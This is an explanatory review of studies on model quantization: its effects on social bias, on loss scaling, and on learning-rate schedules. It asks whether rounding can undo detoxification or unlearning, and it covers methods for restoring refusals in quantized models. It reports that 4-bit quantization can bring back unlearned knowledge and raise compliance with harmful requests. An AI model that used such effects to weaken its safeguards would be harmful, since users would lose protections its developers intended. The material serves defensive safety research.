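Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, quantized 21 checkpoints from different stages of pre-training for each of six Pythia models, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also quantized finished BERT and RoBERTa models, two older families that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text.

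They measured social bias, not toxicity. In StereoSet, one of their three tests, the model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion. The bias score is the percentage of related choices that are stereotyped, so 50 means no preference. A separate language score measures how often the model chooses a related completion over an unrelated one, and higher is better.

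The table shows two checkpoints for each of the four largest models. The earlier one had the best language score after quantization, and the later one had the best score without it. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps. Each cell gives the score before and after quantization to 8 bits.

| Model | Step | Language score | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 50,000 | 91.5 → 90.5 | 67.2 → 64.2 | 60.5 → 58.4 | 63.3 → 63.6 |
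| 410M | 114,000 | 91.6 → 88.7 | 65.2 → 63.3 | 60.7 → 57.8 | 64.5 → 60.9 |
| 1.4B | 29,000 | 91.8 → 91.4 | 65.9 → 66.1 | 61.2 → 59.7 | 64.9 → 63.3 |
| 1.4B | 129,000 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 63.2 → 60.0 | 66.2 → 62.5 |
| 2.8B | 50,000 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 65.3 → 64.1 | 63.5 → 60.2 | 63.8 → 61.9 |
| 2.8B | 114,000 | 92.9 → 90.5 | 67.1 → 64.3 | 63.7 → 58.3 | 66.8 → 62.0 |
| 6.9B | 21,000 | 92.2 → 91.4 | 67.0 → 67.3 | 61.0 → 60.1 | 64.9 → 67.3 |
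| 6.9B | 129,000 | 92.7 → 90.5 | 69.0 → 66.6 | 64.0 → 62.2 | 68.4 → 64.7 |

Without quantization, bias rose from the earlier checkpoint to the later one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This fits the paper's general finding that longer pre-training and larger model size are associated with more social bias.

The paper also puts the best trade-off under quantization at about 20 per cent of the original training time. That figure is based on when the 8-bit models' language scores peaked, which was between 15 and 35 per cent of training time across the six sizes, and not on when bias was lowest. In the table, the 8-bit models were more biased at the earlier checkpoint in 8 of 12 comparisons. Stopping early would therefore improve an 8-bit model's language scores but probably wouldn't reduce its bias.

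At the later checkpoints, quantization lowered every bias score, but it also lowered the language score by 2.2 to 2.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 points at the earlier ones. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from random errors, which push bias scores towards 50. Quantization also did not always reduce bias. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test, BERT Large's race score rose from 60.4 to 63.1. Gonçalves and Strubell describe their results on quantization during pre-training as preliminary.

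### More data or a falling learning rate?

Two papers from 2024 also found that models lose more from rounding the longer they train. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized them with GPTQ. The increase in loss from rounding fitted the formula

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/c},$$

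where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights, $P$ the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since $a$ and $b$ were similar, the increase depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight.

Extra training can therefore make the quantized model worse. Suppose doubling the training data lowers a model's full-precision loss by 0.05 but increases the loss that rounding adds from 0.04 to 0.10. The quantized model's loss is then 0.01 higher than before. Kumar and colleagues observed this effect in their smallest models.

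*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints. For Pythia models rounded with GPTQ, the fitted increase in loss was

$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}.$$

Training a model on ten times as many tokens multiplies the increase in loss from quantization by 3.4, while giving it ten times as many weights reduces the increase by about 40 per cent. Quantizing to 3 bits instead of 4 multiplies it by nearly 5. By the paper's estimate, 4-bit quantization raises the loss of a model with 7 billion weights by 0.2, enough to raise perplexity by 22 per cent, once the model has been trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. At 3 bits, the increase reaches 0.2 after 0.3 trillion tokens.

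These are long extrapolations, because the Pythia checkpoints behind the formula stop at 206 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 16 trillion, or about 2,000 per weight. For that model at 4 bits, the formula predicts a loss increase of about 0.41, which would raise perplexity by half. But in Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests, two 4-bit versions of the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored within five points of the original on MMLU. The Pythia constants probably exaggerate the damage to newer models, and the paper reports separately fitted constants for Llama and Qwen.

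The main cause may be the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, rather than the amount of data, according to Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training so that the model settles. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The error from quantizing it to 4 bits rose early on, stayed fairly flat while the rate was constant, then climbed steeply once the rate began to fall.

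To separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate schedule, the team trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at several points. The resulting models had seen very different amounts of data but lost about the same from rounding. The team also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early in training, the error again grew with the amount of data. When the rate stayed constant until a late drop, the error grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million. Training length may still matter somewhat, but much of its apparent effect seems to come from the schedule. The same doubt applies to the social bias results, because Pythia's learning rate fell as its token count rose.

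The likely explanation is that a low learning rate lets the model settle in a narrower valley of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the weights raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature. With an error of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by 0.1 if it is 20. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature of their 160-million-weight model and found that it jumped when the learning rate fell, just as the quantization error did. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not change the curvature on its own.

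Developers can reduce the damage from quantization through their training choices. Among models with similar full-precision loss, those trained at a higher learning rate degraded less when quantized. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also reduced the degradation. In the OLMo 2 family, averages of models trained on different final data mixtures degraded less at 3 bits than any of the individual models.

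Other training settings also affect how well a model withstands quantization. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models with 6 billion weights that differed in one setting at a time, then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. One setting was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Rounding lowered average task performance by 0.09 per cent with a decay of 0.1, and by 1.36 per cent with a decay of 0.001. When the size of the gradients was also limited, the model with the lower decay gained 0.41 per cent instead. Nearly all the variants had performed about equally well before quantization, so ordinary benchmarks would not have shown which ones it would harm.

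Post-training also changes how sensitive a model is to quantization. Quantizing SmolLM3 to 3 bits degraded it less after training on long texts, much more after a stage that taught it to reason, and then less again after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Detoxification by preference training could therefore raise or lower a model's general robustness to quantization. None of these studies measured toxicity, and a model that predicts text less well after quantization is not necessarily more toxic.

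### Could rounding erase detoxification?

DPO can reduce toxicity through tiny changes to a great many weights. The gaps between 4-bit values are far larger than these changes, so nearly every weight should round to the same value as before detoxification. Even so, a simple calculation shows that quantization need not restore the original, more toxic model.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 weights, the largest of which is 0.1. A 4-bit grid then has a step of 0.1/7, or 0.0143. If detoxification raises each weight by 0.00001 and every input is 1, the neuron's output rises by 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 before rounding.

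After rounding, a weight changes only if it was already within 0.00001 of the point where it would round up. If the weights are spread evenly between grid levels, about 7 in 10,000 (0.00001/0.0143) move to the next level and the rest stay the same. Each of those 7 moves by a whole step of 0.0143, so the total change is again about 0.1.

The average effect is therefore the same as before rounding, but it now depends on how many weights happen to lie close to a boundary. That number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6, which gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.04. The same calculation for other bit widths gives:

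| Bits | Step | Weights that move, out of 10,000 | Average effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 127 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0143 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.0333 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Quantization preserves smaller changes less reliably. If detoxification raised each weight by only 0.000001, an average of 0.7 weights per neuron would round to a different 4-bit value, and about half of the neurons would not change at all. Much of this rounding noise would cancel out across thousands of neurons that push the output in the same direction.

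The calculation assumes equal inputs, changes that all have the same sign, and the same grid for both versions of the model. In a real network, a few weights with very large inputs could dominate the sum and make it noisier. Detoxification can also change the largest weight in a group, which shifts the grid for the rest. GPTQ and AWQ add another complication because they do not round each weight independently.

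Rounding also changes the original model, which is a second source of error. In this example, the ordinary rounding errors add up to a standard deviation of about 0.41, four times the effect of detoxification. The original and detoxified models share almost all of that error, so after quantization the detoxified model should still be less toxic than the original. But it may be more or less toxic than it was at full precision.

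### Suppressed knowledge that returns

Experiments on unlearning give more reason for concern. Unlearning is further training that makes a model forget particular text, such as a copyrighted book. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. In one Harry Potter test, the figure rose from 13 to 89 per cent.

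The team attributes this to weight changes too small to survive rounding, an explanation that the calculation above seemed to rule out. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, and protecting the model's other abilities limits the changes further. Most weights therefore round to the same values as they would have before unlearning, and the quantized model behaves as if unlearning had not taken place.

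Three of the six methods are also closely related to DPO. They treat the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer, without a preferred one. If rounding can undo this kind of training, it could conceivably undo detoxification by DPO too.

The average effect doesn't survive as it does in the calculation, perhaps because the changes are less coordinated than the example assumes or too small relative to the noise. Recall of a fact can also return after only part of the suppression is lost. Suppose the correct name's logit was originally 0.8 above its nearest rival's, and unlearning lowered it by 1. If rounding removes a quarter of that reduction, the name leads again by 0.05, and a program that always picks the most likely token gives the right answer. A continuation test for toxicity samples many texts, so losing a quarter of the suppression would normally raise the measured rate more gradually.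 I inferred these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between them.

One proposed way to keep unlearned knowledge from returning after quantization is to make larger changes to fewer parts of the network. The method raises the learning rate but updates only the modules most closely connected with the text to be forgotten. It reduced the recovery of knowledge, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A detoxification method might need a similar approach to survive 4-bit rounding, at the risk of more damage to the model's other abilities.

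None of these quantization studies tested a model before and after targeted detoxification. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that Tülu 2's toxicity, very low after instruction tuning, stayed very low after 4-bit quantization. But Tülu 2 was fine-tuned on a large, general dataset, which may have changed its weights much more than a few thousand detoxification pairs would. A researcher could fill this gap with little compute by quantizing GPT-2 Medium before and after Lee and colleagues' DPO and checking whether the difference in toxicity remains.

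### Repairing a quantized model

If quantization weakens a model's safety, developers can train the model again afterwards or keep its most important weights at full precision. Researchers developed both approaches mainly to restore refusals.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first measured the damage from quantization in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. With sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals, Llama-2 complied with 29.8 per cent of harmful requests before quantization and 42.4 per cent after 4-bit AWQ. The paper also lists 0.3 per cent for the original model, but that rate comes from ordinary sampling, so it is not a fair baseline for the AWQ figure.

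Some quantization methods include fine-tuning, and the data used for it matters greatly. QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a 4-bit model. After QLoRA training on ten ordinary conversations, Llama-2 complied with 42.3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 85.3 per cent after training on ten harmful examples. A model quantized this way may therefore show the effects of fine-tuning as well as those of rounding.

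Q-resafe repairs such a model by training it with DPO on preference data built using the original full-precision model. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which should preserve the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues report that this restores safety to about the level before quantization. Each quantized version needs another training run, which also requires access to the original model.

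Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, avoid retraining. They score each weight by

$$S = I_{\text{safe}} - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}},$$

where $I_{\text{safe}}$ is the average squared gradient on safety data and $I_{\text{gen}}$ the same quantity on ordinary text. Suppose a weight's gradients are 0.3 and −0.1 on two safety examples and 0.1 on each of two ordinary ones. Then $I_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.05, $I_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.01, and with $\beta = 1$ the score is 0.04. The team adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

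The scores need only 128 examples from each dataset, but the resulting model still takes a lot of memory. In the main experiments the team kept 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, which averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the space needed to record which weights are kept at 16 bits. A model with eight billion weights would take up at least 11.2 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the original and about 4 for a fully 4-bit version, so most of the memory saving from quantization would be lost.

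The first three result columns below show the share of safe replies to harmful requests in three languages. The last column shows the share of harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer, a set of English requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | Version | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe | Do-Not-Answer, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% | 5.4% |
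| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| | Protected | 92.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% | 6.1% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| | Protected | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 3.2% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 3.6% |
| | Protected | 88.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 3.3% |

AWQ did most of its harm in Korean and Arabic, and protecting some weights reversed that harm in all three models. But Llama's improvement is suspiciously large. Its share of safe replies in Korean rose from 15.2 per cent in the original model to 66.1 per cent in the protected one. Keeping some weights unchanged can't by itself make a model safer than the original, so rounding the other 40 per cent, or some difference in the test, must have contributed. The protected model may also refuse more requests of every kind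 in Korean. It did well when the team tested its helpfulness on general English instructions, but they did not report how often it refused harmless Korean requests.

Keeping a smaller share of the weights at 16 bits would save more memory. With 20 per cent, the average is 6.4 bits per weight, and Llama gave harmful replies to 4.8 per cent of the Do-Not-Answer requests, still fewer than the original model did. But its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

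Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their scores with the ones Q-resafe uses to choose weights. They consider their own method better, but the results are mixed. Q-resafe's scores led to fewer harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer at every share of protected weights, while the new scores did better on a separate set of 300 harmful prompts. The comparison left out Q-resafe's DPO training, so it doesn't show which complete repair works better.

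The paper's closest test to toxicity measured whether the models could recognise toxic comments that mention identity groups. AWQ lowered Llama's score only from 0.739 to 0.732, where random guessing would score 0.5. This result is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 0.567 for the same original model.

Neither paper measured how often a repaired model writes toxic text on its own. Q-resafe would be easy to adapt by replacing its safety data with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Weight protection looks less suitable, because DPO spreads its effect on toxicity over so many neurons that preserving that effect might require keeping most of their weights at 16 bits.
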